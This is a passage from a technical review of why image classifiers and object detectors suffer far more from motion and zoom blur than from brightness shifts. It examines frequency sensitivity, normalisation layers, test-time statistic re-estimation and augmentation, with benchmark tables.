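| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| CLIP | 95 | 96 | 76 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter weakened textures, but almost three quarters when the smaller pieces of shape were out of place. This suggests that blur harms networks by softening the edges of small parts, such as an eye or a wheel rim, as well as by removing surface texture.

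However, the test does not measure these two effects of blur separately. The bilateral filter left about half of the high-frequency energy, while a Gaussian blur of σ = 2 left less than a third. Shuffling also creates false edges between the squares. The researchers chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 had labelled them with high confidence, so less typical photographs might give different results.

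### Training networks to use other frequencies

If networks fail on blurred images because they rely on fine detail, reducing that reliance should reduce the failures. To test this, Krishnamachari and colleagues first calculated the gradient, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer). The gradient's Fourier transform shows how sensitive the network is to each stripe pattern. The researchers grouped these patterns by frequency and calculated P(k), the share of total sensitivity that falls on patterns with k cycles across the picture.

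Ordinary ImageNet networks were most sensitive to medium frequencies, while networks trained on the small CIFAR-10 pictures were most sensitive to high ones. "Fine detail" therefore only loosely describes what ImageNet classifiers use. The measure leaves out zero frequency, so it doesn't cover sensitivity to uniform brightness shifts.

To make a network use broad patterns, the researchers added a second penalty during training:

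L = L(labels) + λ · Σ P(k), summed over k > N/6.

L(labels) is the usual penalty for wrong labels, N is the width of the picture, and λ sets the weight of the new penalty. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the new penalty applies to stripes finer than about 6 pixels. These stripes remain in the picture, but training penalises the network for reacting to them. Another version penalised low and medium frequencies to push the network towards fine detail.

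The next table gives ResNet-50's accuracy (%) on the 25 ImageNet categories, with corruptions at severity 2 and λ = 1 for both penalties. The final column is the model's accuracy under brightness shifts minus its average accuracy under the two blurs.

| Training | Clean | Motion blur | Zoom blur | Brightness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 79.8 | 9 |
| Towards low frequencies | 83.8 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 3 |
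| Towards high frequencies | 86.9 | 67.6 | 63.9 | 80.5 | 15 |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 81.4 | 22 |

Blur error changed as predicted in both directions. Shifting the network towards low frequencies closed about two thirds of the gap and hardly affected accuracy on clean or brightened pictures. Shifting it towards high frequencies widened the gap, even though this network was more accurate on clean pictures. These results are the clearest evidence that reliance on fine detail causes part of the harm from motion and zoom blur. But the ordinary network's gap was small, because the test used only 25 categories and a mild severity. The penalty might help less against strong blur, which also removes broader patterns.

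An earlier attempt had the opposite effect on camera blur. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) trained one network to resist high-frequency corruptions and another to resist low-frequency ones, then averaged their predictions. For the first network, they penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring values in its first layer, then trained it further on images with Gaussian noise and slight blur. They trained the second on images with altered contrast.

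The comparison was an average of two networks that had both trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods of varying the training pictures. The specialised pair did better overall, with a mean Corruption Error of 47.9 compared with 51.9. Motion and zoom blur were the only high-frequency corruptions on which it did worse. Its ordinary error rate was about 44% on motion blur and 53% on zoom blur, compared with 39% and 49% for the other pair. On brightness, its error rate was slightly lower, at 27% compared with 28%. The gap between blur and brightness was therefore about 22 points for the specialised pair, compared with 15 for the other.

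The penalty on the first layer was probably not the cause, because the pair's errors fell to about 37% on motion blur and 46% on zoom blur when Saikia and colleagues used it without the additional training on noise, blur and contrast. That training may have undone a benefit of AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each picture, some of them rotated, slanted or shifted. These blends look rather like smears, and AugMix alone had lowered ResNet-50's error from 61% to about 46% on motion blur and from 64% to 51% on zoom blur. The additional training replaced the rotations, slants and shifts with changes that leave objects in place. Its blur kernel was also only three pixels wide, far smaller than the smears in ImageNet-C.

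If this is right, motion and zoom blur are difficult partly because they shift image content as well as smearing it, and a network can't learn to handle that shift from noise or slight Gaussian blur. The experiments did not test this explanation separately.

A later paper, *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), describes a network trained to respond the same way to a CIFAR-10 picture and a blurred, low-frequency version of it. The network did much better on pixelated pictures, but its accuracy on noisy ones fell by 1.9%. This drop is unexpected if reliance on high frequencies is the only problem. The researchers suggest that the method suppressed some details that were still useful in noisy pictures.

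Fog can even lower accuracy more than blur does when networks rely on low frequencies. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained ResNet-50 on pictures of human tissue, fabrics and ground surfaces. Fine patterns predicted the labels better, but most of the networks' outputs depended on a few very broad patterns, such as background shading. Mild fog lowered accuracy by as much as 70%, while mild Gaussian blur had little effect.

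When the researchers then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test pictures, accuracy in fog improved by up to 40%. Accuracy on blurred pictures sometimes rose and sometimes fell, because the networks now used patterns that were more informative but that blur damages. ResNet-50's high sensitivity to blur therefore depends on which frequencies it learned to use from its training pictures, and is not built into the network.

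CLIP is harder to explain in this way. On the ground-surface pictures, Şirin and colleagues found that removing any one of the four lowest frequency bands lowered CLIP's accuracy by 8 to 15 points, which shows that CLIP relies heavily on broad patterns there. But on ImageNet-C, CLIP appears to lose about 42 points to motion blur. The two tests used different versions of CLIP, and CLIP may rely on different frequencies for everyday objects than for gravel and grass. Even so, a network that relies on low frequencies for one kind of picture won't necessarily tolerate blur on another.

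### Why fog and contrast do more harm than brightness

Some low-frequency changes, such as fog and reduced contrast, do much more harm than brightness shifts. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 made far more mistakes on both than on brightened pictures. In tests by Krishnamachari and colleagues, the ordinary network scored 44.6% in fog and 40.9% at reduced contrast, far below its 71.4% on motion blur. Training it towards low frequencies raised the fog and contrast scores slightly, although the trade-off found in 2019 suggests they should fall.

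Part of the problem is what the spectrum of a corruption measures. Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the picture's average intensity m:

Y = m + c(X − m), so Y − X = (c − 1)(X − m).

Here c is the share of the contrast that remains. The difference Y − X has the same mix of frequencies as the photograph, and these are mostly the low frequencies of broad shading. Reduced contrast therefore counts as a low-frequency corruption, even though it weakens fine detail by the same proportion as broad shading. Its high error is compatible with the fine-detail explanation, but shows that a corruption's spectrum is a poor guide to how much it harms recognition.

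Fog adds an uneven haze, which creates broad patterns of light and dark. Yin and colleagues tested whether the frequencies of these patterns alone could explain fog's effect on recognition. They made random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. On the heat map, this network tolerated low-frequency stripes better than an ordinary network did, but it was less accurate in actual fog. It scored 91% at severity 1 and 46% at severity 5, compared with 96% and 74% for the ordinary network. Fog's effect evidently depends on how the patterns combine into a haze as well as on their frequencies. The researchers also suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because broad patterns carry so much of the information in photographs.

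Unlike fog, a uniform brightness shift changes only the average brightness, if no pixels clip. Yin and colleagues trained one network with a built-in high-pass filter that removed the average brightness of each colour channel, along with any exactly horizontal or vertical stripes, so the network could not detect such a shift. If changes in average brightness caused most of the mistakes on brightened pictures, this network should have done much better on them than the ordinary one.

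Filtering out each picture's average brightness barely helped. The filtered network's accuracy fell from 75.0% on clean ImageNet photographs to 69.2% on brightened ones, a loss of 5.8 points, while the ordinary ResNet-50's fell from 76.2% to 69.8%, a loss of 6.5. Most of this small loss probably comes from clipping and from changes to coloured pixels, which the filter can't undo. The ordinary network was already almost as insensitive to average brightness as a network that never received it.

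## Why brightness shifts do little harm: filters, normalisation and training augmentation

In the high-pass experiment by Yin and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 was already insensitive to most of the change in average brightness. This could be due to its filters, its normalisation layers or its training images, each of which has a different effect on blur than on brightness.

### One edge, brightened and blurred

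The first layer of a convolutional network consists of small filters. A filter multiplies each pixel under it by a weight and adds up the products. With the weights [−1, 0, 1], it subtracts the left pixel from the right pixel, so it responds to vertical edges. The table shows its strongest response to an edge where the intensity jumps from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Picture | Left and right pixels | Response |
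|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 added everywhere | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 added, clipped at 1 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Edge spread over 8 pixels | 0.35 and 0.45 | 0.1 |

Adding 0.2 to every pixel raises both sides of the edge equally, so the filter's response doesn't change. Adding 0.5 reduces the response by a quarter, entirely because the brighter pixel is clipped at the maximum value. Blur reduces it by three quarters. The filter compares pixels two places apart, and each pixel on the blurred edge is only 0.05 brighter than the one before it, so the difference falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

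For any filter with weights wᵢ, a constant shift b gives

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + b) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b · Σ wᵢ.

A filter's output changes by b times the sum of its weights. The edge filter's weights sum to zero, so its output doesn't change. A filter that averages three pixels has weights of one third, which sum to 1, so its output changes by the full b. Training doesn't force a filter's weights to sum to zero, and a network needs some filters that register colour or overall brightness. The rule therefore explains why the network tolerates brightness shifts only if the later layers rely mainly on filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. The high-pass experiment suggests that they do, but it measured the network's accuracy, not its weights.

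In colour images, ImageNet-C's brightness corruption raises each of a pixel's three intensities by a fraction k of the shift b, rather than by a constant amount, where k is that intensity divided by the largest of the three. Two browns that differ only in how dark they are have the same fractions, so the difference between them stays the same in all three channels. For a pure red next to a grey with the same largest intensity, the green fractions are 0 and 1, so the difference in green grows by b. Unless intensities clip, brightening therefore preserves shading within one colour and can strengthen a boundary between two.

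Blur spreads the filter's response as well as weakening it. The sharp edge produces 0.4 at two neighbouring positions, while the blurred one produces 0.1 at seven positions and 0.05 at two more. Both add up to 0.8, but most networks set a filter's output to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, the sharp edge still produces a response and the blurred one produces none, although the edge is still in the picture. A filter that compared pixels eight places apart would respond to the blurred edge with the full 0.4. This is consistent with Jang and Tong's finding that filters trained on blurred pictures respond most strongly to coarser stripes.

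### Which normalisation layers cancel a shift

After the filters, most networks rescale their internal signals. A normalisation layer computes

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns. Suppose a corruption turns every x into ax + b. If the layer calculates μ and σ from the corrupted signals, they become aμ + b and aσ, and the corruption cancels exactly. If it uses values stored during training, the corruption passes through.

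Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, does both. During training, it calculates μ and σ for each filter from the current batch of pictures. After training, it uses averages stored during training, so the answer for one picture doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

Other kinds of normalisation layer calculate their statistics from a single picture. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) pooled the outputs of all the filters in a layer and showed that this cancels a rescaling of one input but not a constant shift, because each filter multiplies the shift by the sum of its own weights. If two filters have weights that sum to 0 and 1, a shift of 0.2 raises their outputs by 0 and 0.2. The average rises by 0.1, and subtracting it leaves changes of −0.1 and +0.1. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) describes a simpler layer that doesn't subtract the average and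 only divides by the typical size of the signals.

| Normalisation | Source of the statistics | Rescaling of one picture | Constant shift of one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, in ordinary use | Training pictures | Remains | Remains |
| Instance | One filter, one picture | Cancels | Cancels |
| Group | Several filters, one picture | Cancels | Cancels if their weight sums are equal |
| Layer | All filters, one picture | Cancels | Cancels if their weight sums are equal |
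| Root mean square | All filters, one picture, no mean | Cancels | Remains |

The table describes a layer placed directly after the first filters, with no constants added in between. Real networks are more complicated. A vision transformer, for example, adds a code for each patch's position before its first normalisation, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

ResNet-50 belongs in the first row. Its input normalisation doesn't remove brightness shifts either, because the standard code subtracts fixed averages and divides by fixed standard deviations of about 0.225. ImageNet-C's strongest brightness shift still moves a grey pixel by 2.2 of those standard deviations, ignoring clipping. ResNet-50's tolerance of brightness shifts must therefore come from its learned weights.

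Normalisation layers that use the picture's own statistics seem to help with some changes of light. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) lists accuracy at severity 5 for networks with different normalisation. ResNet-50 with group normalisation instead of batch normalisation gained 10 points on brightness (59.0% to 69.2%), 7 on motion blur (14.5% to 21.3%) and 2 on zoom blur (22.5% to 24.9%). It gained 31 points on reduced contrast (5.5% to 36.3%). Reducing contrast shrinks every difference between pixels by the same factor, and group normalisation cancels that kind of change.

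However, the two networks were pretrained, and their training may have differed in other ways. In the same tests, a vision transformer with layer normalisation reached 54.7% on brightness, less than either ResNet-50, while the ViT-B/16 in *Tempora* reached 77.7%. Both transformers use layer normalisation, so the 23-point difference presumably comes from training.

### Re-estimating the statistics on blurred pictures

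Stored statistics matter more for blur than for brightness shifts. Suppose a filter's outputs have a stored mean of 0 and a stored standard deviation of 0.2. Normalisation turns the sharp edge's response of 0.4 into 2, and the blurred edge's response of 0.1 into 0.5. If blur shrinks all of this filter's outputs to a quarter, recalculating the standard deviation gives 0.05, and the blurred edge's response also becomes 2. Later layers then receive a signal as strong as those they were trained on. A brightness shift needs less correction because filters whose weights cancel produce nearly the same outputs as before.

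Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this correction on ImageNet-C. They replaced the stored means and variances with values calculated from the corrupted pictures, without labels and without changing any weights. When only a few pictures were available, they blended the old and new values:

μ = [N/(N + n)] μ(stored) + [n/(N + n)] μ(new),

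and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of corrupted pictures and N sets how much the stored values count.

Calculating the statistics from all 50,000 pictures with the same corruption and severity raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7% and lowered its mean Corruption Error (mCE) from 76.7 to 62.2. Eight pictures were enough to reach 48.6%. Without blending in the stored values, about eight pictures were needed to outperform them, and improvement slowed after 16 to 32. Even one picture helped if the stored values kept most of the weight, with an mCE of 71.4 at N = 16. Weighting the stored values and the single picture equally raised the mCE to 118, worse than AlexNet. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, independently reached 48.7% accuracy with 32 pictures.

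The gain was much larger for blur than for brightness. ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs fell from 64.9% to 55.7%, while its brightness error fell only from about 32% to 29.1%. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* lists the 29.1% figure. For motion and zoom blur separately, the clearest figures are for the larger ResNeXt-101. The table shows that model's errors before re-estimation, calculated from its published CEs, and after re-estimation, as reported in the self-learning paper. The last column subtracts the brightness error from the average of the two blur errors.

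| ResNeXt-101 | Motion blur (%) | Zoom blur (%) | Brightness (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics | 52 | 57 | 28 | 26 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 46.7 | 46.6 | 25.4 | 21 |
| Re-estimated, then self-trained | 33.4 | 33.8 | 23.7 | 10 |
| With Instagram pictures: stored | 43 | 50 | 21 | 26 |
| Re-estimated | 45.5 | 44.7 | 20.1 | 25 |
| Re-estimated, then self-trained | 33.7 | 33.5 | 19.6 | 14 |

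Re-estimation lowered error by about 5 points on motion blur, 10 on zoom blur and 3 on brightness, which closed only about a fifth of the gap. Self-training closed much more of it. The network treated its most likely labels for the corrupted pictures as correct and trained on them for a few passes.

Self-training changed only γ and β, which make up about 0.2% of ResNeXt-101's parameters. The filters, learned from sharp photographs, stayed the same. They must therefore have already been extracting useful information from the blurred pictures, but the network was combining it in the wrong proportions. So some of the damage that looks like lost detail comes from internal signals being too strong or too weak.

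On the small pictures of CIFAR-10-C, re-estimation alone removed most of the gap between blur and brightness. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, a Wide ResNet's error fell from 22.3% to 10.9% on motion blur and from 24.4% to 9.2% on zoom blur, while its error on brightness barely changed, from 6.7% to 6.8%. Error on reduced contrast also fell, from 17.4% to 8.5%. Re-estimation recovers a larger share of the loss on small pictures, possibly because the blur settings there are milder and leave more of the pattern for rescaling to bring out.

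Schneider and colleagues conclude that changed means and variances explain most of the lost accuracy. The ImageNet-C results don't support quite so much. ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of clean photographs correctly, so the corruptions cost it 37 points on average, and re-estimation recovered 11.5 of them. Another of their own tests points the same way. They measured how far each corruption moved the statistics, fitted a line relating that distance to error on Gaussian blur, and used it to predict the error on the four benchmark blurs. The prediction averaged 54.5% and the real error was 64.9%. (Their weather predictions were too low by about as much, so this isn't peculiar to blur.)

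The method also needs a run of pictures with similar corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) identifies two further problems, small batches and batches in which some labels are much more common than others. If every picture in a batch shows a dog, normalising by the batch's statistics removes some of the information that identifies the pictures as dogs.

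*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* gives an extreme example with Tent, a method that recalculates the normalisation statistics and adjusts γ and β to make the network's predictions more confident. When the images arrived sorted by label, Tent cut the batch-normalised ResNet-50's accuracy from 59.0% to 5.0% on brightness and from 14.5% to 1.2% on motion blur. A camera pointed at one street all day could produce images that are partly sorted in this way.

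### Overlaid copies and motion blur

Training can also prepare a network for blur it has not been trained on. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10, each with one basic kind of augmentation, none of which was a blur, and tested them on motion blur. Following AugMix, they altered each training picture several times at random and blended the results. Geometric augmentations lowered the error on motion blur well below that of a network trained on clean pictures, but colour augmentations did not lower it at all.

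The geometric augmentations worked because overlaid shifted copies look like a blurred picture. Averaging a picture with a copy shifted by 4 pixels splits the edge from 0.2 to 0.6 into two smaller steps, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 0.6, so the edge filter's response drops to 0.2. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels vanish, because the light stripes of one copy fall on the dark stripes of the other. In effect, the blend applies a motion-blur kernel with most of its weights set to zero. Changing the colours of the copies leaves every edge in place, so blending them does not blur the picture.

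Mintun and colleagues then measured the resemblance. They took a network trained in the ordinary way and recorded the signals in its last hidden layer, just before it chooses a label. For a change t, which can be an augmentation or a corruption, they calculated

f(t) = average over pictures of [h(t(x)) − h(x)],

where h(x) stands for the signals that picture x produces. Two changes are similar if they push these signals in the same direction by the same amount. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is

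d = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where f̄(c) is the average effect of the corruption and the minimum runs over 100,000 augmentations drawn from the scheme.

They used the closest augmentation rather than the average one because of a preliminary experiment, in which they trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training pictures were noisy, so a network apparently needs only a few examples of a corruption to cope with it.

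Five geometric and four colour augmentations give 2⁹ = 512 possible schemes, including one with no augmentation. Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each scheme. For each corruption, they then compared the networks' errors with the distances between the schemes and the corruption, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the schemes have the same order by error as by distance and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.86 for motion blur, 0.77 for zoom blur and only 0.27 for brightness, the lowest of the 15 corruptions. Adding horizontal shifts to a scheme brought it much closer to motion blur.

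They suggest that brightness varies too much from picture to picture for the averaged signals to capture it. More simply, ordinary networks may already do so well on brightened CIFAR-10 pictures that little error is left for any augmentation to remove. The measure also relies on a network's own signals, so if the network largely ignores brightness, a brightness shift will barely change them.

Augmentation seems to help partly by changing the normalisation statistics. In a further test, Mintun and colleagues kept a trained network's weights fixed and recalculated only its normalisation statistics on the augmented pictures. The distance still predicted the error on corrupted pictures, though less closely than after full training. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* reports consistent results for a Wide ResNet trained with AugMix. The network's errors were already low, at 7.9%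 on motion blur, 7.0% on zoom blur and 5.9% on brightness, and re-estimating its statistics raised all three by almost a percentage point.

Augmentation also helps less against corruptions that don't resemble the altered training pictures. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary network. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's average error from 58.1% to 49.2% on ImageNet-C, but only from 57.7% to 52.4% on the new benchmark. On the circular motion blur in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 version, AugMix halved the error from 11.8% to 5.9%, while the error with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square regions of the training pictures, was 12.8%. AugMix blends rotated copies of a picture, which resembles circular blur much as blending shifted copies resembles straight blur.

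### Brightness and blur in training data

Networks may tolerate brightness shifts because their training images vary more in brightness than in blur. Photographers take pictures of dogs in sun and in shade, and both belong in a collection labelled "dog", but they usually delete a picture smeared across a sixth of its width. If so, the filters learn to ignore brightness because it does little to predict the label, but they don't learn to ignore strong blur because it rarely appears in training.

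The most-tested network tolerates brightness shifts, but it probably didn't learn to do so from deliberate augmentation. The ResNet-50 that Schneider and colleagues tested comes from torchvision, a library of ready-trained networks, whose original training script randomly crops, resizes and mirrors photographs but doesn't change their brightness.

Other training recipes do vary colour. Mintun and colleagues switched off the colour jittering in the ImageNet recipe they followed, and their ResNet-50 had an average error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C, no worse than the usual 61%. The comparison is rough because they did not save the corrupted pictures as JPEGs, and an average over 15 corruptions could hide a higher error on brightened pictures. A direct test would train one network with brightness changes and one without, and compare them on brightened pictures alone.

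In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, for ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words. They easily found similar pictures, including blurred ones. They also used a CLIP network's features to score how much sets of pictures differ, with higher scores for less similar sets. ImageNet-C scored about 40 against LAION, while a set of deliberately artificial distortions scored about 70. They argue that models trained on such collections do well on ImageNet-C partly because their training data already contains its corruptions.

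Li and colleagues show that web collections include blurred images, but not how many, how strong the blur is, or whether it is rarer than unusual brightness. Exposure to blur in training also does not seem to be enough, since the Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101 and CLIP both still do much worse on blur than on brightness.

Training evidently changed the Instagram network's stored statistics. Re-estimating them lowered the ordinary ResNeXt-101's mCE from 66.6 to 56.7, but the Instagram version's only from 51.7 to 51.6, and it made a larger Instagram network slightly worse. Schneider and colleagues infer that training on so many pictures (3.5 billion, by their figure) had already removed the mismatch, at least in part. If so, the network's remaining errors on blurred images come from its weights. Self-training lowered its error on each type of blur by a further 11 or 12 points, which supports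 this explanation.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that a few examples of a corruption are enough, because billions of web pictures must include many shaky ones. However, the CIFAR-10 experiment applied its corruptions to random pictures, so they covered every kind of object. In a photo collection, motion blur is probably concentrated in pictures of sport, animals and night scenes, so a network may learn to recognise a blurred footballer but not a blurred teapot. Much of the blur in ordinary photographs is also in the background, behind a sharp subject, which could teach a network to ignore blurred regions. Neither idea has been tested directly. Training directly on blur, as in the 2016 experiments, avoids both problems because the researchers choose which pictures to blur.

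### Darkening, clipping and uneven light

ImageNet-C's brightness corruption only raises intensities, whereas dimmer light multiplies them by a factor below 1. If the light falls to a quarter of its original level, the edge from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes one from 0.05 to 0.15, and the filter's response drops to 0.1, the same as its response to the edge smeared over 8 pixels.

Darkening a picture is closely related to reducing its contrast. Darkening by a factor c gives cX, and reducing contrast by the same factor gives cX + (1 − c)m, where m is the picture's average intensity. The two results differ only by a constant, so a filter whose weights sum to zero gives the same output for both. A network that ignored constant shifts would therefore find a strongly darkened picture exactly as hard as one with equally reduced contrast. Reduced contrast harms ResNet-50 about as much as motion blur does, so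 severe darkening may do far more harm than the brightness scores suggest. Paul and colleagues did find, however, that modest darkening made little difference.

Recomputing the normalisation statistics should help here because it cancels a rescaling, but only while the image still holds the detail. An image file with 256 brightness levels uses only about four of them when the light falls to a sixty-fourth of its original level. Rounding then erases the fainter differences, and rescaling can't restore them. In a real camera, sensor noise would hide many of these differences before the light fell that far.

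The example edge disappears after a shift of 0.8, when both sides reach white. ImageNet-C's largest shift is 0.5, and its scores combine clipped and unclipped areas, so they don't distinguish the harm done by lost highlights from the harm done by the shift itself. In a badly overexposed photograph, an edge filter's cancelling weights don't help, because no edge is left to detect.

Uneven changes in brightness can create false edges. The benchmark by Li and colleagues includes a luminance checkerboard, which divides a picture into squares and makes neighbouring squares lighter or darker. Inside each square, an edge filter behaves as it does under an ordinary brightness shift, but at the borders it detects edges that belong to no object. If one square is 0.2 lighter than the original and the next is 0.2 darker, a plain grey wall produces a response of 0.4, as strong as the real edge in the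 first example. The researchers set the strongest level so that either people or a vision transformer could only guess, so the difficulty at that level is partly their choice. Hard-edged shadows, such as those of a fence or a window blind, create similar false edges in ordinary photographs.

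## Object detectors under camera motion and zoom

Engineers build most object detectors from an image classifier. They remove its last layer, keep the rest as a backbone that extracts features from the picture, and add a head that turns those features into boxes and labels. The detector therefore inherits the classifier's tolerance of brightness shifts and its weakness on blur. Camera motion and zoom also make boxes harder to place, because they shift the outlines that the boxes have to fit.

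### Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, at all five severities, to three collections of photographs with annotated boxes. Pascal-C and COCO-C show everyday scenes, and Cityscapes-C shows streets seen from a car. The boxes stay where annotators drew them on the original photographs.

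A detector's mean performance under corruption (mPC) is its average score over all corruptions and severities:

mPC = (1/15) Σ (1/5) Σ P(c,s),

where P(c,s) is the score on corruption c at severity s. Dividing mPC by the score on clean pictures gives the share of performance that survives.

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone kept 60% of its score on Pascal-C (80.5 to 48.6), 50% on COCO-C (36.3 to 18.2) and 33% on Cityscapes-C (36.4 to 12.2). Michaelis and colleagues point out that the Cityscapes street scenes contain many small objects. The Pascal score is also more lenient because it uses only the 0.5 overlap threshold, while the other two average over ten thresholds.

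Better detection heads did little for robustness. Mask R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN and RetinaNet, all with ResNet-50 backbones, also kept about 50% of their scores on COCO-C. A larger backbone helped more, raising Faster R-CNN's score by 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. For most corruptions, detectors lost about the same number of points whichever backbone they had, but for blurs the loss varied with the backbone.

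As with classifiers, how much a corruption changed the pixels was a poor predictor of how much it harmed detection. Faster R-CNN even tended to keep slightly more of its score on corruptions that changed the pixels more (a correlation of 0.45).

### Scores for blur and brightness

The 2019 paper shows its results for individual corruptions only as graphs, but later papers that use the same benchmarks give numbers. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) tests three detectors that search for whatever objects a user names in words. The table shows their COCO-C scores, averaged over the five severities. For each detector, the first row gives the score when a box needs an overlap of at least 0.5 to count as correct, and the second gives the average over the ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

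| Detector | Overlap | Clean | Brightness | Defocus | Motion blur | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 0.5 | 42.9 | 33.6 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 8.5 |
| | 0.5 to 0.95 | 26.4 | 20.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| YOLO-World | 0.5 | 51.2 | 35.6 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 8.4 |
| | 0.5 to 0.95 | 39.3 | 27.0 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 4.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.5 | – | 35.2 | 23.5 | 23.1 | 16.5 |
| | 0.5 to 0.95 | – | 25.7 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 8.6 |

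The table leaves out Grounding DINO's clean score because Chhipa and colleagues took it from another paper. That score, 48.4, is almost twice what they measured at the mildest brightness setting, so the two tests must have differed in more than brightness.

All three detectors did best on brightness and worst on zoom blur. The mildest zoom blur lowered each detector's score more than the strongest brightness shift did. At the 0.5 threshold, for example, OWL-ViT scored 15.8 under the mildest zoom blur and 28.5 under the strongest brightness shift.

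Zoom blur is even more damaging on street scenes. *GIFT* (2026) lists Cityscapes-C results for older detectors and for new ones built on DINOv2, a large transformer trained on unlabelled pictures. In the third row, DINOv2 is frozen: its weights stay fixed, and only the detection head is trained. SoMA also adjusts a small part of the backbone.

| Detector | Clean | Brightness | Motion blur | Zoom blur |
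|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 42.2 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 2.1 |
| Faster R-CNN with AugMix | 39.5 | 33.7 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 33.1 | 13.7 |
| SoMA | 53.5 | 51.5 | 37.7 | 15.0 |

With the ordinary backbone, Faster R-CNN lost 24% of its clean score to brightness shifts, 57% to motion blur and 95% to zoom blur. With frozen DINOv2, a newer backbone, it lost only 3% to brightness shifts and 25% to motion blur, but still lost 69% to zoom blur.

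Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because some of the older rows may be on a different scale. *GIFT* describes all its scores as using the 0.5 threshold, but its figures for a detector trained on stylised pictures, 36.3 on clean pictures and 17.2 on corrupted ones, are the same as those Michaelis and colleagues reported for the stricter average.

The order is the same for infrared images. *WiSE-OD* (2025) applied the corruptions to thermal images, in which bright areas are warm. A detector fine-tuned on clean thermal images scored 70.1 under brightness shifts, 46.0 under motion blur and 16.0 under zoom blur.

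### How zoom blur moves an object out of its box

Zoom blur was only slightly worse than motion blur for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but it was much worse for the detectors above, probably because a detector must also locate the box.

At the strongest setting, zoom blur moves an object outward by an average of about 14% of its distance from the image centre and enlarges it by the same percentage. For example, an object 40 pixels square, level with the centre and 200 pixels to its right, would on average move 28 pixels further right and grow to nearly 46 pixels square. A box drawn at this average position and size would overlap the annotator's box by only about 0.2. The benchmark would count the box as a false detection and the object as missed, even though the detector had found it and named it correctly.

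Larger objects lose less overlap. For an object 200 pixels square in the same place, the overlap is 0.68, which passes four of the ten thresholds. An object in the middle of the picture grows but doesn't shift, so its overlap is 1/z² for an average magnification z, or 0.77 here. Even the mildest zoom blur, with an average magnification of about 1.05, reduces the small object's overlap to 0.58.

Chhipa and colleagues' scores allow a rough test of this explanation. Dividing a detector's strict score by its score at the 0.5 threshold shows how closely its accepted boxes fit. This ratio should fall if zoom blur displaces the boxes, but change little if the blur only makes objects harder to recognise.

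| Detector | Clean | Brightness | Defocus | Motion blur | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| YOLO-World | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | – | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The ratio fell sharply for zoom blur and slightly for motion blur. It hardly changed for defocus, which softens edges without moving objects, so soft edges alone can't explain the looser boxes. The ratio also understates the displacement, because a box pushed below an overlap of 0.5 adds nothing to either score, just as if the detector had missed the object.

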